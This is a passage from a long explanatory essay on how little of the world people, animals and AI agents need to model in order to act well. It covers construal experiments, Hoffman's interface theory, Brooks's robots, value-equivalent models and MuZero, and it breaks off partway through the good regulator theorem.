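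This result complicates the view that people model only what matters. The participants left out a lot, but they kept bumpers that were irrelevant to the answer, because the ball they imagined hit them on its way. What they represented depended both on what the answer required and on how they worked it out.

All these scenes were still pictures with one thing to move and a few obstacles. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies value-guided construal to driving, where leaving out the wrong thing can be dangerous. A driver who thinks only about the car in front while overtaking may hit a car in the passing lane. People also use what they know about familiar places. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone crossing their home town may recall a useful set of landmarks before simulating anything.

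### Learning which details to drop

In *Learning what matters*, Shin and Gerstenberg (2023) tested what happens when people have time to learn which details are relevant. In their first experiment, 482 people watched a machine that switched on for only some objects. For one participant it might respond to cubes but not cylinders, whatever their colour. Most participants made 16 predictions with feedback, then answered a surprise question about which of four objects they had just seen.

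People who misremembered the object tended to choose one with the right shape but the wrong colour, if shape was what worked the machine. This tendency was statistically significant when the last trial gave no feedback (p = .01), but not quite when it did (p = .06). A group that had seen only two trials showed no such bias, and more of them remembered the object correctly. Another group had 16 trials, like the first, but needed both shape and colour for their predictions. They also remembered the object better than the first group, so the number of similar trials probably doesn't explain the errors by itself. It seems that learning to ignore a feature made people worse at remembering it.

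The second experiment shows the same effect on how much detail a model includes. Its 359 participants predicted whether a block sliding down a ramp would cross a finish line. The block could stop at any of four positions, two on each side of the line, and the surprise question was about the exact position. When the block stopped at one of the two positions next to the line, about 90 percent of the wrong answers were on the correct side of it. These participants had watched every combination of block and ramp four times. For another group, the experimenters moved the line so that only the furthest position was beyond it, and the errors changed to match. People had learned where the block would stop only as precisely as the original question required, so their model was too coarse for the surprise question.

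The bias appeared after only four trials, although Shin and Gerstenberg had predicted that it would take longer. But in the ball experiment, people kept irrelevant bumpers in mind, perhaps because each arrangement was new to them and they couldn't learn in advance which bumpers they could ignore.

### Missing a gorilla

People can also fail to notice something conspicuous. In the most famous demonstration, *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), viewers counted the passes made by basketball players in white shirts. About half a minute into the video, a woman in a gorilla suit walked in and faced the camera. Half of the viewers didn't see her, according to Smithsonian magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*. In an older version of the experiment, a woman with an umbrella crossed the court, and only 6 of 28 viewers reported her. People who watched without a task always noticed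 her, so counting the passes caused the others to miss her.

Simons and Chabris found that noticing depended on how hard the counting was and how closely the unexpected figure resembled the things viewers were watching. It didn't seem to depend on how near the figure was to those things. This is hard to reconcile with the maze results, where nearness mattered. But the tasks differ, and attention may stick to objects when people follow moving players and spread over a region when they study a still maze.

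The viewers might have seen the woman with the umbrella and instantly forgotten her. Becklen and Cervone tested this in 1983 by stopping the video at different moments. About a third of viewers reported her when the video ran to the end or stopped just after she left, but only 7 percent did when it stopped with her halfway across the court. Simons and Chabris argue that forgetting would have to be almost as fast as seeing to explain this. They also accept that an object nobody consciously notices can influence what people do next. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) reports newer evidence of some awareness even in people who didn't knowingly see the object.

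### Aware of it, or using it?

The same doubt applies to the maze experiments. Participants rated how aware they had been of an obstacle "at any point", which doesn't quite measure whether it was part of their plan. Someone could look at an obstacle, decide it didn't matter, leave it out of the plan and still truthfully report being aware of it. Participants could also take an obstacle into account early on but forget it before they were asked.

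A reviewer asked da Silva Castanheira and colleagues why awareness should count as a measure of attention. They replied that other measures would also work, but that awareness ratings made their results comparable with the earlier maze experiments and with research on consciousness. They also compared the ratings with measures from separate groups of people. Across obstacles, the ratings correlated at 0.86 with accuracy in the memory test, 0.76 with the chance that people uncovered the obstacle with the mouse, and 0.65 with how long they kept it uncovered.

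The ratings evidently reflect more than how people like to describe their experience. But an obstacle that attracts attention will probably be easier to remember and get a higher rating whether or not it enters the plan. The mouse measure has a different problem, because participants often had to uncover an obstacle before they could tell whether it mattered. Both measures therefore track what people attended to and remembered, and only indirectly what their model contained. The critical obstacles are the best reason to think that people tend to attend to and remember what they model. These obstacles were far from the route, and the non-planners didn't show the same pattern of memory, so planning itself must have drawn attention to them.

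A low rating is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the person had no access to the obstacle. Participants could see the whole layout while they planned the standard mazes. They could leave a lot out of their construal, a small working model of the scene, because they could look again at anything they had ignored. Shin and Gerstenberg's first participants couldn't look again, because the object was gone by the time of the surprise question, and many of them remembered only the feature that made the machine work.

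## Does evolution favour useful perception over accurate perception?

A person who leaves some obstacles out of a construal can still be right about the others, and a tick can be right about the few properties of a mammal it responds to. But the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman claims that even what animals and people do perceive is not veridical, meaning that it doesn't accurately represent the world as it is independently of the perceiver. If he is right, intelligent creatures get by with a picture of their surroundings that is false as well as incomplete.

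### Perception as a desktop

In his interface theory of perception, Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be far apart on the disk, and a desktop that showed their true locations would only distract the user. He thinks natural selection gave each species an interface of this kind. In *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh, and Prakash argue that space, time, and objects with shapes and positions are the wrong terms for describing reality. Since a neuron is an object in space, they regard it as only an icon and predict that neurons cause none of our behaviour.

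Everyone in this debate agrees that the senses have a limited range. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) note that people see only a narrow band of light, but argue that even within its range perception is not veridical, meaning that it does not preserve the structure of the world. If that structure is an order, such as from quiet to loud, veridical perception must never rank a greater amount below a smaller one. This standard is lenient because perception can lump many amounts together as long as it keeps them in order. A coarse, selective model can still be veridical.

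### Sorting water by amount or by payoff

Suppose an animal finds pools that hold 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of water, each equally common. It may go thirsty at a small pool and drown in a large one, so the payoffs for drinking, in survival and offspring, are 1, 5, 5 and 1. The animal has only two percepts, red and green.

An animal that sorts pools by amount sees red for 1 or 2 units and green for 3 or 4. The average payoff is 3 for both colours, so they don't help it choose. An animal that sorts by payoff sees green for 2 or 3 units and red for 1 or 4. The average payoff is 5 for its green pools and 1 for its red ones, so it can drink at green pools and leave more offspring. But its colours don't follow the order of the amounts, because red covers both the least water and the most.

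*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* gives a similar example with imaginary foragers, as well as the opposite case, in which the payoff rises steadily with the amount and the forager that sorts by amount wins. The argument against accurate perception therefore needs a reason to expect payoffs like those for drinking. One reason is that bodies have to keep oxygen, blood sugar and much else within limits, so a middling amount is often best.

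The other reason comes from counting all the possible payoff functions. With ten amounts and ten possible payoffs, there are ten billion ways to assign a payoff to each amount, and only 92,378 of them preserve order, meaning that the payoff never falls as the amount rises. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* proves that the proportion of functions that preserve structure approaches zero as these numbers grow, for orders and for three other mathematical structures, and concludes that the probability of accurate perception is zero.

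That conclusion depends on treating every payoff function as equally likely, including those in which 5 units are deadly, 6 are ideal and 7 are deadly again. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor considers it unwarranted to assume that payoffs have little to do with the structure of the world, and Martínez cites her with some sympathy in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*. Drinking is an intermediate case, because its payoffs don't rise steadily with the amount, but similar amounts are usually about equally good.

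### The Fitness Beats Truth theorem

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues prove a theorem about two competitors that have the same percepts, unlike the animals in the water example, which sort the world differently. The competitors differ only in how they choose between percepts. Both know the payoff f(w) of each state of the world w, how common each state is, and which percepts it can cause.

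- The Truth strategy finds the most probable state behind each percept on offer, looks up the payoff of that state, and chooses the percept with the highest result.
- The Fitness-only strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could be behind a percept x, weighted by their probabilities: F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x). It chooses the percept with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues illustrate the difference with three foods and two percepts, here called A and B:

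| Food | How common | Payoff | Probability given A | Probability given B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The Truth strategy takes A to be food 2, worth 4, and B to be food 3, worth 3, so it chooses A. But the average payoff is 5 for A and 6.6 for B, so the Fitness-only strategy chooses B and does better. The Truth strategy loses because it ignores the one-in-five chance that B is the rare food worth 20.

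The theorem covers all possible payoff functions and all possible ways for some states to be more common than others. If the animals have |X| percepts, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, and so eventually drives it to extinction, is at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

This comes to 1/3 for four percepts, 1/2 for five, 0.8 for eleven and 0.98 for 101. It is 0 for three percepts and −1 for two, so the theorem guarantees nothing about an animal whose only percepts are red and green.

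The first part of the proof shows that Truth can at best match Fitness-only, which always prefers the percept with the highest average payoff. Prakash and colleagues then estimate how often the two strategies prefer the same percept. They count |X| ways to coincide out of |X|(|X| − 1)/2 pairings, which gives 2/(|X| − 1), and subtract this from 1 to get the probability that the preferences differ. This estimate is less secure than the first part because it treats the pairings as equally likely, even though both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities. For instance, if each percept had only one possible cause, the two strategies would always agree, however many percepts there were.

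The theorem also probably doesn't show that accuracy loses to usefulness. Fitness-only uses the probability of every state of the world, while Truth keeps only the most likely state. An animal that wanted an accurate picture of the world, including its own uncertainty, would keep all the probabilities. It could then make the same choices as Fitness-only.

Prakash and colleagues chose the most likely state because vision scientists commonly use it as their best estimate of what is there. They don't believe that perception infers states of the objective world, and they gave both strategies probabilities over world states only so that the two could compete. The abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* presents the result as conditional on the assumption that perception does infer such states. The theorem is therefore an argument against a rival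 theory using that theory's own assumptions, and it is strongest against the version in which perception settles on a single best guess.

### More than one goal

The animal at the pools may want to fish as well as drink. Suppose larger pools hold more fish, so that the payoffs for fishing are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average payoffs for red and green pools are then:

| Goal | Sorting by amount | Sorting by drinking payoff |
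|---|---|---|
| Drinking | 3 and 3 | 1 and 5 |
| Fishing | 1.5 and 3.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

Sorting by the drinking payoff is useless for fishing, but one extra goal isn't always enough to make accurate perception the better strategy. If the animal can always find both colours of pool, sorting by payoff gets it 2 more than sorting by amount each time it drinks, and 1 less each time it fishes. Sorting by amount does better overall only if the animal fishes more than twice as often as it drinks, or has other goals for which the amount matters.

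Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, simulated what happens as goals multiply. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents and 11 resources in a fixed order. Each agent saw each resource as either red or green, initially at random. It made 100 choices, each from 2 to 11 resources and under a payoff function drawn from a set. The agent knew which payoff function applied, worked out which colour had the higher average payoff, and took a resource of that colour. It could change which colour it preferred, but not which resources looked red or green.

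Agents left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each of an offspring's 11 colours had a 0.1 percent chance of flipping. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each of nine set sizes, from 1 payoff function to 2,000. They left out functions that only rise or only fall, like the one for fishing, because those trivially favour accuracy. They counted a perceptual system as veridical if neither colour appeared in two separate stretches of the order. About 99 percent of the possible systems fail this test, so the starting populations were almost entirely non-veridical.

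With one payoff function, the most common perceptual system at the end was veridical in only 8 percent of simulations, much as in Hoffman's own. The figure was 12 percent with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97 percent with 2,000. Few animals may have hundreds of separate goals, but a second set of simulations showed that two are enough to favour veridical perception if they differ sufficiently. A veridical system emerged in about 10 percent of simulations when the two payoff functions overlapped almost completely, 91 percent when they overlapped by half, and 100 percent when they overlapped by about a tenth.

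The winning systems were accurate but very coarse. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82 percent of the final agents split the 11 resources into a group of five and a group of six, so they could only tell the lower half from the upper half. The agents lost almost all the detail but kept the order, so these simulations support selective perception and count against Hoffman's stronger claim.

In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh saw no principled reason why several payoff functions should lead to accurate perception, but left the question open until someone modelled it. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash later replied to the psychologist Gary Lupyan, who had objected that organisms face many tasks. They said evolution could build a separate representation for each goal, which would take a lot of resources, or a single one for all goals, which would serve each goal less well. They expect a compromise, with several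 representations but fewer than there are goals.

This reply matters because every agent in the simulations had just one representation. Berke and colleagues argue that accuracy should still win if goals greatly outnumber the dimensions an animal can perceive, but they didn't simulate this. They also assume that changing goals doesn't change how things look. They cite visual illusions, which persist after people learn the truth, but acknowledge that the assumption is controversial. The maze experiments don't contradict this assumption, because a goal can direct attention to an obstacle without changing how it looks.

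Their result also requires neighbouring resources to have similar payoffs. If payoffs varied at random, no perceptual system would beat any other. Berke and colleagues reply that in such a world there would be no point in perceiving the resource. This is also a good answer to the argument that counts all possible payoff functions, because most of those functions are erratic in this way.

### More than one clue

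Accurate perception can also benefit an animal that has a single goal but must combine clues to reach it. Martínez gives the example of bark beetles, some of which use both smell and bark colour to choose a tree to feed and breed in. In his model, the strength of a smell ranges from 0 to 1, and the beetle's sense of smell turns it into one of four signals. The best strength is 0.2 if the bark is dark and 0.8 if it is light. Dark and light bark are equally common, and the beetle can see which is which.

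If the signals follow the payoffs for one kind of bark, the beetle does badly on the other, and its average payoff is about 0.40. If they follow both sets of payoffs at once, the average is 0.44. The best strategy keeps the signals in order of smell strength and averages 0.66. The beetle then chooses the weakest smell on dark bark and the strongest on light bark. How good a tree is depends on both its smell and its colour, so it works best for the signals to show how strong the smell is and for the beetle to choose at a later stage, when it also has the colour.

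The advantage appeared once the two peaks were more than about 0.15 apart, and an interface strategy won only when the payoff curves mostly overlapped. However, the interface strategies in this comparison seem to use a simpler rule, always taking the highest-ranked signal regardless of the bark. Some of the gain may therefore come from the more flexible rule rather than from putting the signals in order.

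### When the payoffs change

In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023) accept that perceiving usefulness wins as long as the environment stays the same, but they argue that partly accurate perception wins when it changes. They imagine sparrows that eat worms. The worms evolve to be smaller, so a sparrow needs more of them. A sparrow that perceives only how good a patch would have been before the change will keep choosing patches with the old number of worms, while one that perceives number and size can move to a better patch.

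The same thing can happen at the pools if the animals come to need more water. The payoffs for drinking from pools of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units might become 1, 1, 5 and 5. Pools of 2 or 3 units would then average 3, as would pools of 1 or 4, so sorting by the old payoffs would no longer help. An animal that sorts by amount would only have to learn that green pools, which average 5, are now better than red ones, which average 1.

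The psychologist John Hummel had raised a similar objection, and Hoffman, Singh and Prakash answered that an interface could in principle adapt as quickly as accurate perception. Prakash and colleagues add that their theorem holds at every moment, because both strategies always face the same payoffs. But the theorem assumes that the animal already knows the current payoffs and that its percepts stay fixed. Angelucci and colleagues are concerned with how long the percepts themselves take to change, and they expect this to take generations. To answer their objection, a defender of the interface theory would have to show how an animal could re-sort its percepts within its lifetime.

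Angelucci and colleagues also repeat an objection about keeping the body in balance. An organism often needs to know whether it has too much or too little of something. An animal that sorts pools by payoff knows that a red pool is bad, but not whether to look for a larger or a smaller one.

### What is a percept about?

Whether a percept is accurate depends on what it represents. Hoffman thinks the male jewel beetles that mated with beer bottles mistook them for females. According to Martínez, the philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected that the beetle's percept may represent only a shiny brown surface, in which case the percept was correct and the beetle did the wrong thing. Similarly, the animal that sorts pools by payoff perceives nothing false if green means "2 or 3 units". Its percepts don't distinguish between those two amounts, and they group the other amounts oddly, but they are distorted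 only if green is supposed to mean more water than red.

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash replied to another critic that their simulations had covered every possible definition of veridical perception. But they classified ways of mapping states of the world to percepts. Cohen asks what the percepts mean, and classifying the mappings doesn't answer that. Berke's team and Martínez both accept Hoffman's standard for the sake of argument, so their results don't depend on the answer to Cohen's question.

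In *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, Edelman (2014) agrees with Hoffman that a percept can't resemble its object, but argues that relations between percepts can match relations between objects. For example, two yellow bananas can look more like each other than like a green one, and actually be more alike. Someone can also be right that lightning causes thunder without knowing what either is. And a percept can be reliable simply by being the same each time the same thing reappears, as when we recognise a familiar face.

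Sorting pools by payoff distorts the world by the standard of similarity, because pools of 1 and 4 units look alike and pools of 1 and 2 units look different. Edelman expects perception to preserve similarity only among things that are fairly alike, and only if small changes in the stimulus cause small changes in the percept. He conjectures that evolution tends to produce senses that work this way. A sense could also be useful while getting quantities wrong and relations right. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and so survives more often. If its vision shortened every distance by a third, the animal could still tell which of two predators was closer.

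Human hearing seems to preserve order too. Perceived loudness rises with the pressure of the sound wave, roughly as pressure to the power of 0.67 for a 3,000-hertz tone. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* answers that measuring pressure also depends on human perception and concepts. The match would then be between two kinds of human observation, and wouldn't show that either preserves the structure of reality.

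This reply protects the theory from such experiments, but it also weakens the case for it. Scientists learned by observation and measurement that too much oxygen is harmful and that male beetles mount bottles. If those methods reveal only the human interface, so does the evidence that payoffs diverge from reality. Edelman noticed a similar tension in a 2015 paper by Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, who denied that perception is tuned to truth but also described the environment as highly structured. When Hummel objected that nobody could ever know whether the interface theory was true, the three replied that no scientific theory can be proved, and that theirs makes predictions that experiments could refute. This defends the theory as testable science, but it doesn't explain why its defenders can rely on biological observations.

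## How little can an agent model and still act well?

In the evolutionary simulations, agents with very coarse perception chose well among many resources. The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and tried to build robots that acted well with almost no internal model. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that senses the right things often enough can look at the world instead of relying on memory.

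Brooks argued against the usual design of the time, in which a vision system turned the scene into symbols and a central program reasoned from them. He thought the right description of a scene depends on the task. A monkey trying to reach some bananas needs to know where the boxes are and what is above what, but this doesn't help it tell whether the bananas are rotten.

### Robots built in layers

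Brooks built his control systems in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced some behaviour by itself. His first robot, Allen, had three:

1. The lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, stronger for closer obstacles, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push.
2. The second layer chose a random heading every ten seconds or so and added it to the push.
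3. The third layer chose a distant place to head for. It used the turning of the wheels to check the robot's progress, and corrected the heading when the lower layers had steered the robot off course.

A higher layer could replace a lower layer's messages with its own, but the lower layer kept running. Allen could therefore explore without losing its ability to avoid people.

A later robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. The modules that produced its behaviour sent each other no messages. A laser system found a can and lined the robot up with it. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert resembled Uexküll's tick, since each action produced the cue for the next. It also coped well with surprises because it had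 no expectations of what would come next. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert grasped it and drew back its arm as usual.

Brooks did use a map when a robot had to reach a particular place. The robot Toto recognised walls, corridors and clutter as landmarks, assigned a small group of processes to each, and linked the groups for neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, activation spread from it along the links and guided the robot there. Brooks compared this map to the one in the rat's hippocampus. He remarked that critics often took his paper *Intelligence without Representation* to advocate "absolutely no representation", as quoted in a later historical survey with the same title.

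By 1990 the approach had produced robots that walked over rough ground, followed people and collected cans, but Brooks said he still needed ways to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate, to combine information from several senses, and to build new behaviours automatically. He hoped that more sophisticated abilities would follow. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, whereas expert knowledge is only a few hundred years old, so he thought reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense and move. He rejected another possible reading of this history, that symbols were the crucial invention and sped everything up, because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his.

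There are also things no robot can sense, such as what would happen if it took the other corridor or whether the floor will be wet in an hour. People in the maze experiments could look again at an obstacle, but they still had to imagine the route.

### What a model has to get right

An agent that has to predict can still ignore whatever makes no difference to its choices. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) made this idea precise. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following that policy from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. A value function gives this number for every state.

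An agent can work out a policy's value function by starting with any estimate, v, and repeatedly applying a calculation called the Bellman update:

T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

Here A is the action that policy π chooses in state s, r is the reward for that action, S′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) reduces the weight of future rewards. Each update replaces the old estimate for a state with the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state.

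To calculate a Bellman update, an agent needs the rewards and the probabilities of the next states, which it can take from a model. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. The models can differ in every other way. If one of them is the true model of the environment, the other is good enough for planning with those policies and functions.

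Suppose a robot tries to move from a hall to a door. It succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays in the hall. Being at the door is worth 10 and being in the hall is worth 4. With no discounting and no reward for the move itself, the move is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The robot's model wrongly predicts that the weather will never change, but neither value depends on the weather, so the model also gives 8.8.

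Now suppose a wet door is worth only 2 and rain comes with probability 0.3. Being at the door is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 on average, and the move is worth 0.8 × 7.6 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.88. The model still gives 8.8. It is just as wrong about the weather as before, but now the weather affects a value that the robot uses.

Whether this error does harm depends on the alternatives. If staying at its charger were worth 8, the robot would go to the door when it should stay. If staying were worth only 5, the robot would still correctly go to the door. Value equivalence is therefore stricter than an agent needs for a single choice.

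### More goals leave fewer adequate models

A value-equivalent model can even be wrong about where the robot will end up. Suppose being on a mat near the door is worth 8.8. A model that predicts the robot always lands on the mat gives the right value for the move in dry weather, although the robot never lands there.

The mistake shows when the robot has a second goal, such as delivering a parcel to the door. For that goal, the door might be worth 1 and the hall and mat 0. The move is now worth 0.8, but the mat model gives 0. Only the true probabilities give the right answer for both goals: 0.8 for the door, 0.2 for the hall and 0 for the mat.

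Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the class of value-equivalent models but never enlarge it. When the sets contain every policy and every function, only the true model is left. An agent that cannot represent the true model then has no adequate model left.

They also put a limit on how much freedom remains at each stage. Suppose the rewards are known and there are |S| states and |A| actions. For m policies and k functions that are suitably independent of one another, the number of dimensions along which an adequate model can still vary is at most

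|S|(|S||A| − mk)

An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has a transition function with 39,600 free numbers. Four policies and 50 functions leave at most 20,000 of them free, and four policies and 100 functions leave none. A function that is a weighted sum of others in the set adds no new requirement. So the variety of the agent's goals matters as well as their number, much as in the evolutionary simulations.

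Most agents have too little capacity to model everything, so Grimm and colleagues tested what a limited model should capture. They compared value equivalence with the standard method, maximum likelihood, which fits a model to make the observed transitions as probable as possible, whether or not they matter for reward. In each experiment, they collected data from an agent acting at random, trained a model with each method, found a good policy for each model, and tested that policy in the real environment.

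Two of the test environments were a grid of four connected rooms and a game of catching a falling object. The researchers limited the models' capacity by restricting how many independent patterns their transition tables could contain. When the training targets were the value functions of randomly generated policies, the value-equivalent models led to better policies in every comparison, and their advantage was largest when capacity was most limited. With other choices of functions, they still did better in most comparisons, including on a task in which neural networks learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. These are small tasks, and the experiments didn't test whether a model built for one goal was useful for another.

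### MuZero

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, had a model of this kind and did well on much harder tasks. It matched or beat the best programs of its time at board games, including chess and Go, and at Atari video games. MuZero chooses a move in three stages:

1. It converts the current board or screen into an internal state, which is a list of numbers.
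2. Its model predicts how this internal state would change under various sequences of actions, and estimates the reward and value at each step.
3. A search through these predictions selects an action.

MuZero's model is trained to predict rewards, values and which actions are good. The training doesn't require its internal states to contain enough information to redraw the board or screen. If the background of a game has no effect on the score, the model can ignore it.

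In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues offered an explanation of why this works. They require only that a model give each policy the same long-run value it has in the real environment. Many different models can meet this condition, even when it covers every possible policy, and the best policy in any of these models is also the best in reality. One of their models of the four rooms allowed diagonal moves that the real grid forbids. Its errors balanced out, so it still gave every policy the right value and was good enough for perfect planning.

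This seems to conflict with the earlier result that only the true model survives when the sets include everything. But proper value equivalence keeps the rewards fixed, so it concerns many ways of pursuing one goal. For a given policy with transition probabilities P and rewards r, the value function is

v = (I − γP)⁻¹r

where I is the identity matrix. Many different P can give the right v for one r. But only the true P gives the right v for every possible r, so a model that had to serve every goal would again have no room for error.

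With some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues showed that MuZero's training pushes its model towards the correct long-run value for the policy it is currently following. Their guarantee of perfect planning requires correct values for far more policies, including every policy that always makes the same choice in the same state. They therefore stored some of MuZero's earlier policies and trained the model on those as well. In runs of 500 million frames, this produced a small but significant improvement in the median score across 57 Atari games.

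Other developers have since built models that predict much more than value. Genie, a system from 2024, learned from 200,000 hours of video to predict the next frame. Such models can generate unrealistic futures. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) suggests that restricting their predictions to possible actions might help.

### Modelling only the actions that work

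Khetarpal and colleagues applied this restriction to planning with large language models. A language model may contain information about almost any situation, but using the model to predict the result of every conceivable action takes a lot of computation and produces many mistakes. The researchers borrowed Gibson's term affordance for a situation and an action that together are likely to produce the result the agent intends. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when a robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. A partial model predicts results only for the affordances.

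Some affordances are useful for many tasks. A robot can pick up an uncovered block whether it is building a tower or clearing the table. Putting a red block on a blue one may be useful for the tower but pointless if all the blocks must go in a box. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent that reliably completes long sequences of afforded actions must encode a partial model of those actions. They also prove a result about how much a partial model can speed up search.

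Suppose a robot can choose from 20 actions at each step, and only one sequence of five actions will complete the task. If it tries sequences at random, it will need 20⁵ = 3,200,000 attempts on average. With a partial model that considers only four actions, including all the necessary ones, it will need 4⁵ = 1,024. But if the partial model leaves out a necessary action, the robot will never succeed.

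The remedy is to occasionally try actions outside the partial model. If one of the five necessary actions is missing from the model and the robot spends a fifth of its choices on the 16 neglected actions, it needs 50,000 attempts on average. The robot can't know the best fraction in advance, so Khetarpal and colleagues designed a method that adapts to each task. For sequences of length L, the method needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as the best fraction would, or about 35 times as many for five actions. In this example, that is at most about 36,000 attempts if the partial model contains every necessary action and 1.8 million if one is missing, both fewer than the full search needs.

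The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together on a table. A language model predicted the result of each action, given a few examples. For the partial model, the language model first listed the actions that were possible, with the help of written rules such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. The researchers allowed four simulations per search. With three blocks, the averages over four runs were:

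| Model | Search score | Calls to the language model | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 40 | More than 10; never finished |
| Partial | 3.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial, with a correct list of possible actions supplied | 5 | 15.75 | 2 |

Planning with the partial model found a solution when planning with the full model didn't, but it required slightly more calls to the language model because it also involved working out which actions were possible. Providing a correct list of possible actions eliminated most of those calls. When the robot carried out its plans with five blocks, its average reward was 1.56 with the partial model and 0.79 with the full one. With seven blocks, the averages were 0.21 and −0.84. These results come from only four runs, and the partial model's rewards with seven blocks had a standard deviation of 0.62, about three times their average. People also had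 to write the rules about what was possible, which Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

In another test, the researchers gave the robot a perfect simulator but made the list of possible actions less accurate. The search then failed badly because it used its limited budget to simulate the wrong actions, so the simulator's accuracy did not help.

### Deciding what to leave out

In the block experiments, people decided what the robot should model. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) presents an algorithm that makes this decision from the agent's own experience. It is meant for agents that can't learn even an exactly value-equivalent model and so must accept some error.

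Their method borrows from the theory of data compression, which asks how much information a copy must keep to stay within a given error. Here M is the environment, M̃ is a simplified version, and d(M, M̃) is the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates. If the designer allows an average error of D, the smallest amount of information that the simplified version has to keep is

R(D) = min I(M; M̃), subject to E[d(M, M̃)] ≤ D

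where I(M; M̃) measures how much information M̃ contains about M. Before each episode, the agent uses its current beliefs about the environment to find the simplification that achieves this minimum. It picks an environment at random according to those beliefs, simplifies it, and follows the best policy for the simplified version. Then it updates its beliefs.

Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the idea with an agent that faces many separate problems at once. The first offers a reward of up to 1, the second up to 1/2, the third up to 1/3, and so on. An agent that tries to learn everything will spend time on problems that offer almost no reward, when it could learn the first few and ignore the rest. But small rewards can add up. With 1,000 problems, the first ten can yield at most about 2.9 in total, while the other 990 can yield about 4.6. Which problems the agent can ignore depends on how much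 reward its designer is willing to lose.

The algorithm comes with a limit on regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. Over K episodes of H steps each, the expected regret is at most

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D

The first term is the reward lost in learning the simplified environment, and the second is the reward lost by having simplified it. Γ is an upper limit on the squared regret per unit of information the agent gains. The proof assumes that such a limit exists, and the paper leaves that question for future work. For 100 episodes of ten steps, with a maximum reward of 1 per step, an allowed error of D = 0.0001 makes the second term 20, out of a possible total reward of 1,000. Raising D to 0.01 makes it 200, but leaves the agent less to learn.

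With ten times as many episodes, the first term grows about threefold, while the second grows tenfold. If these limits are a fair guide to actual losses, an agent should learn a more detailed model the more episodes it has ahead of it. A designer can also start from the agent's capacity and look for the best model that fits within it.

The algorithm reduces what the agent has to learn, but it needs the agent's beliefs about the full environment to decide what to drop. Finding the best construal of a maze raised a similar problem. An agent too limited to hold detailed beliefs about the full environment would need a less demanding way to choose, such as the just-in-time method.

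## How much must an agent know to reach many goals?

Brooks's robots worked with almost no model, and MuZero learned only what affected its results, but each system had a narrow job. Several researchers have tried, most famously in 1970, to prove that an agent with a wide enough range of abilities must contain a model of its surroundings, however its designers built it.

### The good regulator theorem

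A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, such as an airport's control tower or the part of a cow's brain that keeps its blood at a steady temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that regulation requires building a model. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate its owner's survival successfully and efficiently.

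Their proof covers much less than this. In it, an event s in the system and the regulator's response r together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the same outcome occurs every time. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same event, and these lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by favouring the response that leads to the more common outcome, so it wasn't optimal after all.
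2. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without any loss.
3. The simplest optimal regulator therefore follows a fixed rule, h, that assigns one response to each event.

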